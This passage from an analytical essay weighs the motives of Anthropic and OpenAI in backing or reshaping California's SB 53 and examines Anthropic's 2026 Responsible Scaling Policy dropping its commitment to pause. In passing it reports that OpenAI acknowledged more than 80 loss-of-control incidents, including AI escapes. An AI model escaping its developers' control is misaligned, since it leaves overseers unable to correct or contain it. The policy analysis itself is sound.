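Amodei's reply is strong on start-ups, but it doesn't rule out that the law gave Anthropic an advantage over other large companies. Anthropic was already publishing a framework and detailed system cards, so complying took it little extra work, while a rival that disclosed less would have to do more. But Anthropic had adopted those practices before any law required them, which is some evidence that it thought them worthwhile in themselves.

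OpenAI took longer to accept SB 53. It lobbied against the bill in 2025, and in a public letter to Newsom it warned against placing large companies' burdens on small ones: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot". Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said such opposition showed that the legislation was "actually doing something", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Opposition is weak evidence that a law works, because companies oppose rules they expect to be expensive, and an expensive rule may still achieve little. Wiener said in February 2026 that it was too early to judge the law's effectiveness.

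In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Constantin, it was the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. Besides the monitoring duty, OpenAI wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development. It said it was trying to raise standards across the industry.

Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared specialises in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, that the extra staff, technology and review committees could form a "moat" protecting established companies from newer ones. He added that the protections might still be necessary.

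Kimura's argument applies mainly to a future, broader law. If the revenue threshold stayed where it is, the new duties would fall on competitors that can afford them, such as Google and Meta. OpenAI would still benefit, but for a different reason. It says its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and used meaningful amounts of computing power. Having accepted these burdens, it would lose less ground if the law imposed them on its rivals too. In the model, OpenAI has already incurred c and is asking the state to raise s.

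A company that sincerely wanted more safety would also ask for this, since a precaution does less good if competitors skip it. The details of a proposal reveal more about a company's motives than the fact that it made one. OpenAI's proposed monitoring duty covers the kind of attack that had already embarrassed the company, but might not cover an escape that threatened no third party's data. Support for a wider duty to report every loss of control would have been stronger evidence of sincerity, because OpenAI had acknowledged more than 80 such incidents and would have had a lot to disclose.

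### Anthropic's revised promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

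Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense to keep unilateral commitments while competitors were racing ahead. The policy argues that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would then set the pace of development. The rivals model leaves out this possible harm, because it assumes that acting alone hurts only the firm.

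The argument has some force. If a pause at Anthropic left everyone else's plans unchanged, it would remove one source of danger and might give more influence to companies that take less care. But the argument is also very convenient for a company that makes money by continuing to develop AI. It depends on Anthropic's judgement that its rivals are less careful, and any of those rivals could say the same.

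A careful developer's pause might also influence its rivals. OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators soon after Anthropic announced them in September 2026, although on weaker terms. If companies respond to each other like this, a developer that acts first raises s for the others. But matching a pause would be a much bigger sacrifice than admitting a few evaluators, so the example is only weak evidence that rivals would do it.

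Tying a pause to a lead also fails when the race is close. No developer then has a significant lead, so if all of them adopted Anthropic's condition, none would pause, however dangerous their models had become. A promise to pause if named rivals did the same would avoid this problem and still protect a company from falling behind alone. The companies might need reassurance that such an agreement was legal under competition law. They would also need a way to check that the others had stopped training, which none of the American safety laws provides.
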